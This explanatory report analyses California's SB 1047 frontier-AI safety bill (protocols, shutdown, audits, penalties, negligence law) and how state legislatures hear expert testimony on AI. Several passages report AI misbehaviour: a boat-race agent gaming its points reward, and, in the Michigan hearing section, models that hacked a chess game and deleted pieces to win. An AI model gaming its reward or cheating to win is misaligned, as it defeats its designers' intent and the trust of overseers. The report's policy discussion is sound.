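The developer would have had to do most of the preparation before training began. It would have had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with security that took account of sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, meaning it could stop the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so it would not by itself have prevented a developer from publishing a model's weights. Before a shutdown, the developer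 would have had to consider whether hospitals or other critical services depended on the model.

The central document was the safety and security protocol. In it, the developer had to explain how it would:

- test whether the model and its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- account for the possibility that someone would modify the model or use it to build another dangerous one
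- decide when to carry out a full shutdown
- change the protocol itself

The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. A promise to "test thoroughly" would have been too vague, but a developer could probably have met the standard by committing to have four outside biologists try for two weeks to get weapons advice from the model, and to delay release if any of them succeeded.

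The bill would have required the developer to make a senior employee responsible for ensuring that staff followed the protocol. The developer would have had to review the protocol every year, publish a copy and send that copy to the attorney general. It could have redacted trade secrets, legally confidential information and details that would endanger the public, but the attorney general could have demanded the full text. After any material change, the developer would have had 30 days to publish an updated copy.

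Developers would have chosen their own tests and limits without needing official approval. This made the bill adaptable, since nobody in 2024 knew which tests would be useful in 2027, but it also would have let a developer write a weak protocol and start training. The state's main recourse would have been to argue later that the protocol fell short of reasonable care.

### Duties before use or release

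The next set of duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company would therefore have had to meet the same requirements before letting its engineers write ordinary product code with a new model as before selling access to it.

The bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting harm, back to the model. It could not have used or released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

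A dangerous capability alone would not have triggered this ban. The risk from a model that could give useful advice on making a pathogen might have been reasonable if the developer kept the weights on its own servers, blocked requests for such advice and monitored for attempts to get around the block. Publishing the model's weights would have been much harder to justify, because users could remove the safeguards. Brookings concluded that the bill would have made open release more difficult if a jury considered it careless, but only to the extent that existing tort law did not already do so.

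The ban was worded more strictly than the bill's other duties. Elsewhere the bill required reasonable care, which a developer can take and still misjudge the danger. The ban applied whenever there "is an unreasonable risk" and did not mention what the developer knew. A court would probably have judged the risk by the evidence available at release, but a cautious lawyer would have worried about the difference in wording.

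### Duties after release

The bill would have required the developer to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and another every year while the model remained in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the statement. It had to describe the critical harms the model might cause, the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the signing officer had checked that the company was complying.

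From January 1, 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen the unredacted documents, recorded any violations and assessed the company's internal controls, and the developer would have published a redacted report. The state's binding rules for these audits were not due until January 1, 2027, so the first audits would have relied on auditors' general best practices.

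A developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, counting from when it learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had happened. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

In each case, the event would have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. A leak of customers' chat histories would not have qualified, nor would a model ignoring an instruction and deleting someone's files. The developer would have judged this first, so it could have chosen not to report an ambiguous event unless an auditor or employee disagreed.

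### Cloud providers and employees

The bill would also have imposed duties on companies operating computing clusters that met the capacity threshold in Biden's executive order, 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing power for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's use of the cluster.

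These rules resemble the identity checks that banks make on new customers. The operator would not have had to turn anyone away, or to report customers to the state unless the attorney general asked. The checks would mainly have helped the state find a developer that had not come forward.

Under SB 1047, a developer could not have stopped an employee from reporting a violation to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punished the employee for doing so. Employees of covered developers would have had the same protection if they reasonably believed that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the bill did not cover the model and the company had broken no law. The bill would not have protected people who went to the press. Its definition of an employee included corporate officers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risks of critical harm.

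Developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints, give each person who complained a monthly update, and pass the complaints to uninvolved directors and officers every quarter. This would have made it harder for a chief executive to keep a safety warning from the board.

### The Board of Frontier Models and CalCompute

SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, to update the compute thresholds, issue rules for auditors and publish guidance on preventing critical harms. If the agency missed the first deadline for the thresholds, the original figures would have stayed in force. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect.

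The governor would have appointed five members of the board, subject to Senate confirmation. One would have come from the open-source community and one from the AI industry, and the other three would have been experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The Assembly Speaker would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two more members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. This would have barred shareholders in frontier developers from the industry seat, ruling out many of the people who knew most about frontier training. The board would have had no power over individual models.

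SB 1047 would also have set up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups access to computing power. The cluster would preferably have been at the University of California. The group would have had to report to the legislature by January 1, 2026, but the planning depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### Penalties and other remedies

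The attorney general could have asked a court for a civil penalty if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a developer, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for each later violation. These penalties would have applied to violations on or after January 1, 2026.

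For the $150 million model in the table, the maximum penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a second, or $60 million for both. For a $1 billion training run, it would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a second. It was less clear which training costs would count for a fine-tuned model. If a company spent $15 million fine-tuning the $150 million model, the maximum penalty for a first violation might have been $1.5 million, or $16.5 million if the original training also counted.

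These sums are small beside the harms the bill aimed to prevent, since $15 million is 3 per cent of $500 million. But the attorney general could also have sought damages, which the bill did not cap, and punitive damages under existing California law. Developers could not have used contracts to pass liability on to customers. If a company had set up subsidiaries to avoid liability unreasonably, a court could have made the related companies pay too.

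Cluster operators would have faced much lower penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules would also have faced civil penalties.

Under the bill's final text, the attorney general could have sought a civil penalty without a critical harm, because a single injury or a theft was enough. If poor security let thieves take a model's weights, the developer might have owed a penalty before anyone misused them. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without showing that harm had already occurred. Brookings described a narrower power, writing that the attorney general could sue only when a critical harm was imminent or had already happened, and attributed that limit to a request from Anthropic.

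Still, Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The state would therefore have struggled to punish a developer that published its protocol late or wrote a careless compliance statement, unless the failure also endangered someone. This was a weakness because the bill relied heavily on such documents.

### What reasonable care added to negligence law

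Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that a victim normally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused an injury that courts recognise. The usual standard is reasonable care, which is the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same position. Following industry custom is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless.

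AI developers already owe this duty. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), they owe it to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that supporters of SB 1047 cited this existing duty to argue that the bill was modest, and Brookings agreed that the bill largely clarified existing law. That fairly describes the standard, but the bill would have changed when the standard applied and who could enforce it.

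SB 1047's biggest change would have been to cover carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone. Choi points out that a driver who runs a red light without hitting anything may get a traffic ticket, but nobody can sue the driver for negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case in which researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines could plausibly sue under existing law. If an engineer had caught the worm just before it reached the internet, nobody would have had a claim, however poor the company's precautions were. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to report the near miss if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and the attorney general could have sought a penalty if a violation had posed an imminent threat to the public.

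The bill also addressed misuse by customers, an area where existing law is uncertain. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect some courts to hold a developer responsible for failing to guard against foreseeable misuse. Others might refuse, as some have in cases against gun manufacturers. SB 1047 would have resolved this uncertainty for the attorney general's lawsuits by requiring developers to take care not to "materially enable" a critical harm.

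*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises this use of negligence because developers would be policing their customers' behaviour under a standard that judges and juries defined during litigation. That standard is uncertain because, as Choi notes, software engineers have never agreed on what reasonable development practice is. Choi suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors.

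The bill would have reduced this uncertainty somewhat by requiring courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer could have followed its protocol fully and still lost in court. Guaranteeing immunity to any company that followed its own plan would have rewarded companies for writing undemanding plans.

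SB 1047 would have given victims no new right to sue, but it might have strengthened their existing negligence claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The published protocols and audit reports would also have helped victims show what a developer knew and what its competitors were doing.

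An essay in Lawfare on the spring version of the bill argued for strict liability instead, because developers would otherwise profit from a risky product while other people bore part of the cost. SB 1047 would have left that cost with the victims whenever a developer had taken reasonable care, unless another law applied.

Neither strict liability nor negligence works well for the largest disasters. A company worth $20 billion cannot pay more than about $20 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster costing $200 billion than one costing $20 billion. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan adds that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, and concludes that government institutions or neutral experts need to check developers' work in advance. SB 1047 would have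 reduced the incentive to avoid investigating, because it made the investigation compulsory and counted its rigour in the developer's favour. But the auditor would have reported only once a year, possibly months after a model's release, and no outside expert would have had to agree beforehand that the model was safe enough.

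## How do state committees receive expert testimony?

State legislators hear from experts in public at committee hearings, where a witness may have anywhere from two minutes to half an hour to speak. They also learn from letters, staff reports, task forces and private meetings. They get most of the technical detail in writing or in private, because public testimony is often very short.

### Informational hearings

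At an informational hearing, a committee hears from invited speakers to learn about a subject and does not vote on a bill. California legislators held two on AI in February 2024, six days apart, while their colleagues were introducing dozens of AI bills.

The Senate Governmental Organization Committee and a budget subcommittee held the first hearing on February 21. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), they invited academics, a California technology company and the state departments carrying out Governor Newsom's 2023 executive order on AI. One of the academics was Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor of law, political science and computer science. CalMatters is a non-profit news organisation that records every word spoken in the legislature.

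Ho said that AI research had become so expensive that only a handful of companies worked at the frontier. He argued that government could not govern AI without understanding it, yet fewer than 1 per cent of people with AI doctorates went into public service. State computer systems were also badly out of date. Twelve states, including California, ran unemployment insurance on a programming language from 1959, and during the pandemic the system's timeliness rate fell from 97 per cent to just above 50 per cent. He recommended that California train its civil servants in AI, recruit more technical staff and give researchers public computing power through projects such as CalCompute, which was part of SB 1047.

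A witness speaking at an ordinary pace can say about 300 words in two minutes. Ho's opening statement was more than 900 words long, which gave him room to present evidence. He described how his laboratory had helped Santa Clara County match bilingual contact tracers with patients who needed them, which improved same-day contact tracing by 12 per cent. But his subject was the state's ability to use and oversee AI, and he told senators to reject "science fiction images of technology replacing humans".

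Michael Karanicolas, who ran a technology-policy institute at UCLA, advised the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee not to "boil the ocean" and to write rules for particular applications. SB 1047 took the opposite approach, regulating the largest models whatever their use. The committee staff's background paper, *California at the Forefront* (2024), mostly lists 40 AI bills and resolutions, and gives SB 1047 two sentences. Another researcher, Annette Bernhardt, prepared five pages of testimony on what AI could mean for public-sector workers (Bernhardt, 2024).

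Both chairs had their own AI bills pending, and Ho praised Senator Steve Padilla's plan for a state AI research hub. Opponents of that plan would have had their own witnesses at a bill hearing. At an informational hearing, the chairs and their staff choose the speakers, so a chair can use the hearing to build support for a bill that is not formally under discussion.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee held the second hearing on February 27, its first informational hearing on AI since 2018. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said members would not discuss particular bills, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). She wanted them to understand what AI was before they considered the more than 30 AI bills already introduced in the Assembly. Members could question the speakers after each panel, and the public could speak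 at the end.

Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley began with the basics of machine learning. She explained that a program that labels anything round and red with a stem as an apple will miss a green apple and accept a tomato. Engineers can measure such errors by training the program on some labelled examples and testing it on others. She also described a program that engineers had trained to win a boat race by rewarding it with points. It learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses, and never finished. This is a simple case of a system pursuing its measured goal in a way its designers did not intend, which is one reason some people worry about losing control of advanced models.

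Nonnecke told the committee she disagreed with some of its opening remarks. She thought the excitement over generative AI was distracting people from older systems that had been making decisions about them for decades. An invited expert with enough time can tell legislators they are asking the wrong question, which is hard to do in a two-minute statement for or against a bill.

By 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was hearing about frontier risk directly. Its May 27 agenda, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), lists Yoshua Bengio as the first speaker on a panel called "Frontier models and catastrophic risks." According to CalMatters' transcript, Bauer-Kahan told members that the committee had already held hearings on AI at work and on the use of technology in violence against women, and that it planned one on health care for the next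 day.

### Bill hearings

Bill hearings give witnesses much less time. When the Assembly Judiciary Committee met on July 2, 2024, its chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position on the bill, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). The four main witnesses on a bill therefore had about eight minutes in total, plus any time members spent questioning them.

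The Senate Judiciary Committee has used the same limits. Its chair, Thomas Umberg, called the brief statements of position "me too" testimony (CalMatters). At another hearing, he required main witnesses to attend in person, limited all phone comments to 15 minutes, and told anyone with more to say to send a letter (CalMatters). Bauer-Kahan's committee allowed each witness two minutes in April 2025, when it had twelve bills to hear (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025), and three minutes the following January, when it had two (CalMatters, 2026).

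Many members may miss even this brief testimony. Kalra began the July hearing before a quorum had arrived, so the witnesses on the first bill, about lawsuits against affordable housing, spoke to a committee that could not yet vote. The bill's author had also brought a land-use lawyer to answer technical questions. This lets a committee hear from an expert without using a witness's two minutes, but only if a member asks a question.

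CalMatters (2025) found that legislators and advocates spent an average of 32 minutes over the whole 2025 session publicly discussing each of the 1,657 bills that had at least one hearing. A few controversial bills took hours, so the typical bill probably got less than the average.

Some committees also control what evidence a witness may cite. The 2025–26 *Committee Rules* of the California Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection require bill authors and witnesses to give the committee's lawyer any study they cite at least seven business days before the hearing. The committee will not consider a late study unless a court would accept the material without proof and the chair allows it. The rule gives staff time to read a study and find its flaws, but it could exclude a laboratory's test results on a model released the week before.

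Those rules do not require witnesses to testify under oath or disclose who funds them, although other state laws and rules also apply. Ohio makes testimony easier to examine. For each bill, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page lists every witness's organisation and stance, with a copy of the written testimony. Supporters of House Bill 628 included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Greg Allen of the Wadhwani AI Center and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. The list does not show who funds a think tank's work.

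In New York, the Assembly committees on consumer affairs and on science and technology took testimony on AI and consumer safety in general, rather than on a specific bill. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *Testimony on Consumer Protection and Safety Relating to the Use of AI* discusses automated decisions in both government and business. Testimony on a subject can address a wider range of issues than testimony on a bill, but legislators then have no text to test it against.

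### Sponsors and their witnesses

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. California calls that legislator the author. According to the California State Assembly's *Glossary*, a sponsor in California is whoever developed the bill and advocates its passage, which may be a legislator but is often an outside group. SB 1047's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

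The outside groups that sponsor bills in California often write the talking points and take the lead in testifying, according to *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, an investigation by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. When its reporter asked Assemblyman Ken Cooley about the complex wording of his bill to change the state's climate law, he answered, "I am certainly not an energy expert." KQED also found, in *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*, that 116 of the 120 legislators carried at least one sponsored bill in 2013–14, and 20 carried ten or more.

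Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, rejects the criticism that legislators and their staff do not fully understand sponsored bills and let the sponsor make the decisions. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, Micheli (2024) points out that the state's own lawyers draft the final text, and that the bill author's staff complete the committee's paperwork, deal with opponents and negotiate with other offices. According to California Globe, committee analyses also always name the sponsor, while some states do not list a bill's supporters and opponents.

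Micheli shows that a sponsor does not control the process. But the staff tasks he lists are mostly political and administrative, and a legislator's office can do them all well without being able to judge whether a technical claim is true. On a frontier AI bill, the sponsor may be the only organisation on the legislator's side that can make that judgment, and it has already decided that the bill should pass. Opposing witnesses provide some check, though they usually have interests of their own.

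### Letters and staff analyses

A letter can include calculations and references that a witness has no time to present. Its first reader is usually a consultant, which is what California calls a committee's professional staff member. Consultants write the committee analyses, such as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047, which covered both sides of the argument over the compute threshold. Members who read it learned more about the dispute than they could have from eight minutes of testimony.

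Staff also write background papers for informational hearings, and these can shape what legislators say. *Understanding AI* (2024), which staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote for the February 27 hearing, describes AI as "math, not magic" and as something people can understand and regulate. Bauer-Kahan made the same point in almost the same words when she opened the hearing. The paper explains neural networks, compares open and closed models, and lists dozens of uses for AI, from credit scoring to defusing explosives.

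Nonnecke praised the paper's account of deep learning, but it contains mistakes. It describes OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as a generative adversarial network and contrasts it with a competitor that uses a diffusion model. But OpenAI had used diffusion models for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. This mistake was harmless because no bill depended on it. A mistake about a bill's contents can do more damage, and one occurred in Michigan the following year.

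### A hearing in Michigan

Michigan's House Bill 4668, which resembled SB 1047, would have required large AI developers to publish and follow safety protocols, hire an outside auditor every year and set up a channel for employees to raise warnings anonymously. Representative Sarah Lightner introduced it on June 24, 2025, and the House Judiciary Committee heard it the next day, which left outside experts almost no time to respond to the official text.

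Two people from AI safety organisations testified in support. Daniel Kroth, a senior researcher at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, told members that some advanced models that were losing at chess had hacked the game and deleted pieces to win. "Hacking to win at chess is almost funny," he said, but it would be less funny in a hospital or factory control system. The other witness, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, said many experts feared a much more dangerous situation within a year, according to *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI As Its Creators Struggle To Control It*, from the Michigan political news service MIRS.

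The chess example worked well as testimony because it was short and concrete and described something that had already happened. Doris's forecast was harder for members to assess because he cited the worries of unnamed experts.

Members mostly asked about law. Representative Douglas Wozniak asked who would be responsible if an AI system reprogrammed itself and committed a crime, and Kroth answered that the developer "can be held accountable". That may be true under other laws, but the bill, Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), did not make developers liable for their models' crimes. It let the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million for breaches of the safety, reporting and audit rules. Other members asked who would enforce the rules and whether they would conflict with the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation.

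Anyone trying to learn what the bill covered could have found four different answers. The nonpartisan staff analysis, House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), and the two news reports, by MIRS and by Nichols for Michigan Advance, each got at least one basic fact wrong:

| Document | Damage needed for a "critical risk" | Spending that makes a company a "large developer" |
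| --- | --- | --- |
| Bill text (Michigan Legislature) | Over $1 billion | $5 million on one model and $100 million in a year |
| House Fiscal Agency | Over $1 million | $5 million on one model and $100 million in a year |
| MIRS | Over $1 billion | $5 million on one model or $100 million in a year |
| Nichols | Over $100 million | $5 million on one model or $100 million in a year |

The damage threshold in the staff analysis was a thousandth of the real one. An AI-assisted theft of $2 million would have counted as a catastrophe, so a member who read only the analysis might have thought the bill was about ordinary crime. The news reports kept a high damage threshold but wrongly suggested that the bill applied to any company that had spent $5 million on a model.

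The Judiciary Committee approved the bill without amendment on September 10. The House then sent it to the communications and technology committee and, a week later, to the regulatory reform committee, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025).

### Select committees and task forces

Many legislatures also learn about AI from temporary groups they set up to study it. In the California Assembly, a select committee can hold informational hearings and issue reports but cannot hear bills. Task forces may include outsiders as well as legislators. The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026) reproduces the instructions given to one such group. The group must first agree on common definitions for future laws, then study AI's uses and costs in state government, the economic promise of data centres, and ethical, legal and privacy concerns. With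 so many topics to cover, it could easily give catastrophic risk little attention.

The Speaker of the Texas House created the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies on April 2, 2024, and wanted a first report by May 16, just over six weeks later. The committee held one hearing, on April 29, which lasted five and a half hours. The committee's *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) summarises testimony from twelve people, so they had about 27 minutes each on average, including questions, which is more than ten times what a main witness gets in California.

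Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, gave the committee a live demonstration. He had ChatGPT write a phishing email using the LinkedIn page of the committee's chairman, Giovanni Capriglione. He also showed how to make fake photographs from a single portrait and clone a voice from a YouTube video. Members could see for themselves how easy this was. Experts on catastrophic risk have a harder job because nobody can safely show a committee a model helping someone make a pathogen.

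The Texas committee relayed its witnesses' recommendations without endorsing any of them, and some conflicted. Andrew Cates, a lawyer who works on elections, wanted to make deceptive political deepfakes a felony. Hansen thought criminal penalties might be too severe and preferred civil lawsuits. The report also includes some weak evidence. Drew Hamilton, who directs a cybersecurity centre at Texas A&M, had asked ChatGPT about AI and cybersecurity and kept getting answers about climate change. The report calls this an example of "poisoned" data, but odd answers do not show that anyone tampered with the training data.

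The committee used AI to finish in seventeen days. Software transcribed the hearing, and a language model summarised it and picked out the best quotations and main recommendations, which people then edited. This is a sensible use of AI for a small staff, but it means the model's selections influenced which parts of the testimony other legislators would read.

Studying a subject between sessions is particularly useful in states with short sessions. In October 2025, months before New Mexico's next regular session, a legislative committee received a presentation on software that helps employers hire, set pay and dismiss workers. According to the slides, published by the New Mexico Legislature, some companies claimed to have human reviewers when the software was making the decisions, and the public knew this only because of whistleblowers and journalists. Legislators could consider this for weeks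 without an approaching vote. However, by the time there is a bill, members may have moved on or the technology may have changed.

### Briefings from NCSL

NCSL runs a task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy that brings together legislators and staff from many states. Jacqui Irwin, a member of Bauer-Kahan's committee, co-chaired the task force. She told the February 27 hearing that Professor Friedler, one of that day's speakers, had addressed the task force in Rhode Island the year before. An expert who speaks to NCSL can therefore reach legislators in several states at once and may be invited to testify in some of them.

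The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is especially good at showing legislators what other states are doing. NCSL's *State Legislative Update* (2024), a set of slides from May, maps which states had AI bills pending or enacted, with a separate map for deepfakes. NCSL's primer on regulating AI drew on a bipartisan group of 34 legislators and five staff members (NCSL, 2023). These materials help a legislator find a bill to copy, but the maps don't show whether the enacted laws work.

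Companies have good access to these meetings. The agenda for a September 2023 session, NCSL's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy*, lists Microsoft's director of US AI policy as a speaker and sets aside half an hour for Google's work on AI. Tabin (2024), writing for NCSL, reported that the task force's 2024 summer meeting drew more than 100 legislators, state staff and private-sector members of NCSL's foundation. The foundation paid for a meeting in Tampa the following February, according to NCSL (2025). Legislators should hear from these companies because they have real expertise, but Google's half hour was fifteen times as long as a witness's slot in Sacramento, with no opposing witness to follow.

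### Does short testimony favour organised interests?

Critics say two-minute testimony favors groups with permanent staff at the capitol. A union or trade association can send someone to every hearing, knows how to make a point quickly and can bring a dozen allies to state their support. A scientist who lives elsewhere and has a complicated finding to explain cannot easily do any of this. Personal connections also help. At Kalra's July hearing, Assemblymember Eloise Gómez Reyes said she could support the housing bill "most especially because of the witness", who had once been her legislative director.

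However, being organised does not guarantee success. CalMatters (2024) examined every organisation that had taken a position on at least 25 California bills since January 2023. Unions, social justice groups and defence lawyers got their way most often, while business, police and anti-tax groups did much worse. Many business groups have plenty of money and skilled lobbyists, so the most likely explanation is that Democrats hold large majorities and already agree with the unions. If so, the results are weak evidence of how well anyone testified.

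Smaller groups also seem to benefit from writing letters. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, by Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, examines California climate bills from 2001 to 2020 using lobbying records, letters and an index of how varied each bill's supporters were. Bills were more likely to pass committee when smaller, less politically active groups wrote in support, particularly when those groups differed from one another. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the letters from the appeal of the bills, since a popular bill would attract varied supporters anyway. It also does not measure whether legislators understood the science.

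Defenders of short hearings reply that the parties negotiate bills beforehand, and the same July hearing supports them. One bill would have given more power to the inspector general of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. Unions had objected, so its author agreed before the hearing to amend it. The amendments guaranteed employees notice of their right to union representation and required the inspector to seek cooperation before issuing a subpoena. Three unions then used their few seconds of testimony to withdraw their opposition. More time for witnesses would have changed little, because the parties had already settled the details.

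The detailed work does happen in private meetings, but that makes the fairness problem worse. People with lobbyists get these meetings most easily, and the public cannot check what anyone said in them. CalMatters' *What did California lawmakers talk about this year?* reported that legislators often act on bills after secret negotiations with lobbyists and very little public discussion. An outside expert's best opportunity is therefore to write to the committee's staff before they finish the analysis. Giving staff more time and more scientific training would help more than giving witnesses five minutes instead of two.

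California's privacy committee has tried this on a small scale. Nonnecke credited its 2024 primer on AI to "Slater", presumably Slater Sharp, who had been the committee's science fellow. CalMatters recorded Bauer-Kahan announcing in 2026 that Sharp was returning as a senior consultant. Such a staff member can read every letter, question both sides for as long as necessary and tell the chair when a witness is wrong. A part-time legislature with 160 employees is unlikely to have anyone in that role, so its members depend much more on whoever testifies.

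## What did experts tell California's committees, and did it change the bill?

Experts and lobbyists changed SB 1047 a great deal, but mainly through letters and meetings. At hearings on April 2 and June 18, 2024, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted the committee's amendments before the first witness spoke, so testimony could affect only later versions. Few of the later changes can be traced to testimony.

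### Who testified

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 2, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on June 18, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. The speakers included:

| Speaker | Hearing | Affiliation | Background | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sneha Revanur | April, June | Encode Justice, a co-sponsor | Founder of a youth movement on AI, aged 19 | For |
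| Nathan Calvin | April | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor | Policy lawyer | For |
| Ari Kagan | June | Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor | Founder of an AI start-up | For |
| Dan Hendrycks | July | Center for AI Safety | AI researcher | For |
| Chris Painter | June | METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Policy director | Neutral |
| Ronak Daylami | April, June | California Chamber of Commerce | Policy advocate | Against |
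| Laura Bennett | July | California Chamber of Commerce | Lobbyist | Against |
| Jess Miers | April | Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group | Computer scientist and law lecturer | Against |
| A scientist the transcript does not name | June | A San Diego weather-forecasting firm | Builds forecasting models | Against |
| Ion Stoica | July | UC Berkeley | Computer scientist, co-founder of Databricks | Against |

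Most of these people were professional advocates. None spoke directly for a company training the largest models, although Wiener pointed out that Chamber of Progress's members included Google, Meta and Amazon. Much of the lobbying also took place out of public view. The Senate committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, said he had received only two letters opposing the bill but "a bazillion phone calls", according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

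### What testing would cost

Painter gave the most useful technical evidence of the three hearings. Wiener had also brought him to the April hearing, but nobody asked him anything. On June 18, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what testing for catastrophic dangers involved and how long it took. Painter told her that METR takes no position on legislation. He then said, according to CalMatters, that testing models at the time took "single-digit weeks" and cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few million. He said that would be a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run.

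His arithmetic is correct. Tests costing $300,000 would add 0.3 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, and tests costing $9 million would add 9 per cent. The bill covered new models only if they cost at least $100 million to train, so few developers would have faced a higher percentage. On a $1 billion run, the same tests would add less than 1 per cent.

But Painter's estimate covered only the time a developer needs to get early evidence that a dangerous capability is absent. If the first tests suggest that the capability is present, the developer has to test further and build safeguards. His figures also left out security against foreign spies, outside audits and the cost of a delayed release. A nine-week wait would delay $45 million of revenue for a company that expected to earn $5 million a week from a model.

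Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before release, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing. Those months included work on the model itself, so the two figures don't conflict. Altman's figure is probably the better guide to how long a careful release took.

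Nobody on the committee asked how METR had arrived at its numbers. METR had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Painter was in a position to know, but a law requiring tests would also have made METR's expertise more valuable. He volunteered that there were still many ways to run the tests and that new ones were emerging, which helped the other side.

### The case against the bill, and the replies

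The San Diego firm forecast the weather for thousands of small areas, and its customers included farmers, wineries and the Nature Conservancy. Its scientist told the June hearing that the bill would not cover the firm's current model, though the firm might one day spend $100 million on training. The scientist also said that small companies customise larger companies' models, so rules that slowed the large developers would eventually hurt their customers. Wiener had already dismissed claims that the bill would sweep in tiny start-ups as "scare tactics", but that did not address the indirect costs to small companies.

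The indirect costs are real but hard to measure. If a court had ordered a developer to shut down a model, every firm that had built on it would have lost part of its product. Daylami objected that the June text might require a developer to shut down even harmless uses. But by Painter's figures, routine testing would probably have cost a large developer too little to affect its prices much.

The scientist said an arsonist could use a forecast that helps prevent forest fires to find out which day will be driest, and added, "I am liable for that." The example was weak, because the firm almost certainly would not have been liable under the June text. The bill excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, and its listed disasters did not include arson by a person. Neither Wiener nor any committee member pointed this out.

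In April, Miers argued that the bill would protect the big companies with a "regulatory moat", because it put most duties on developers of new models and exempted models derived from existing ones. But a big company would have had the same duties for its next model if it trained that model from scratch.

Her better point was that computing gets cheaper, so a threshold based only on the number of operations would soon apply to smaller firms. The March text had no cost threshold. If prices halved every two years, Heim and Koessler's $70 million training run would cost $35 million in 2026. Umberg called this a legitimate concern and asked for specific wording. Wiener said he fundamentally disagreed that the bill favoured big companies, but by June the bill covered only new models that cost more than $100 million.

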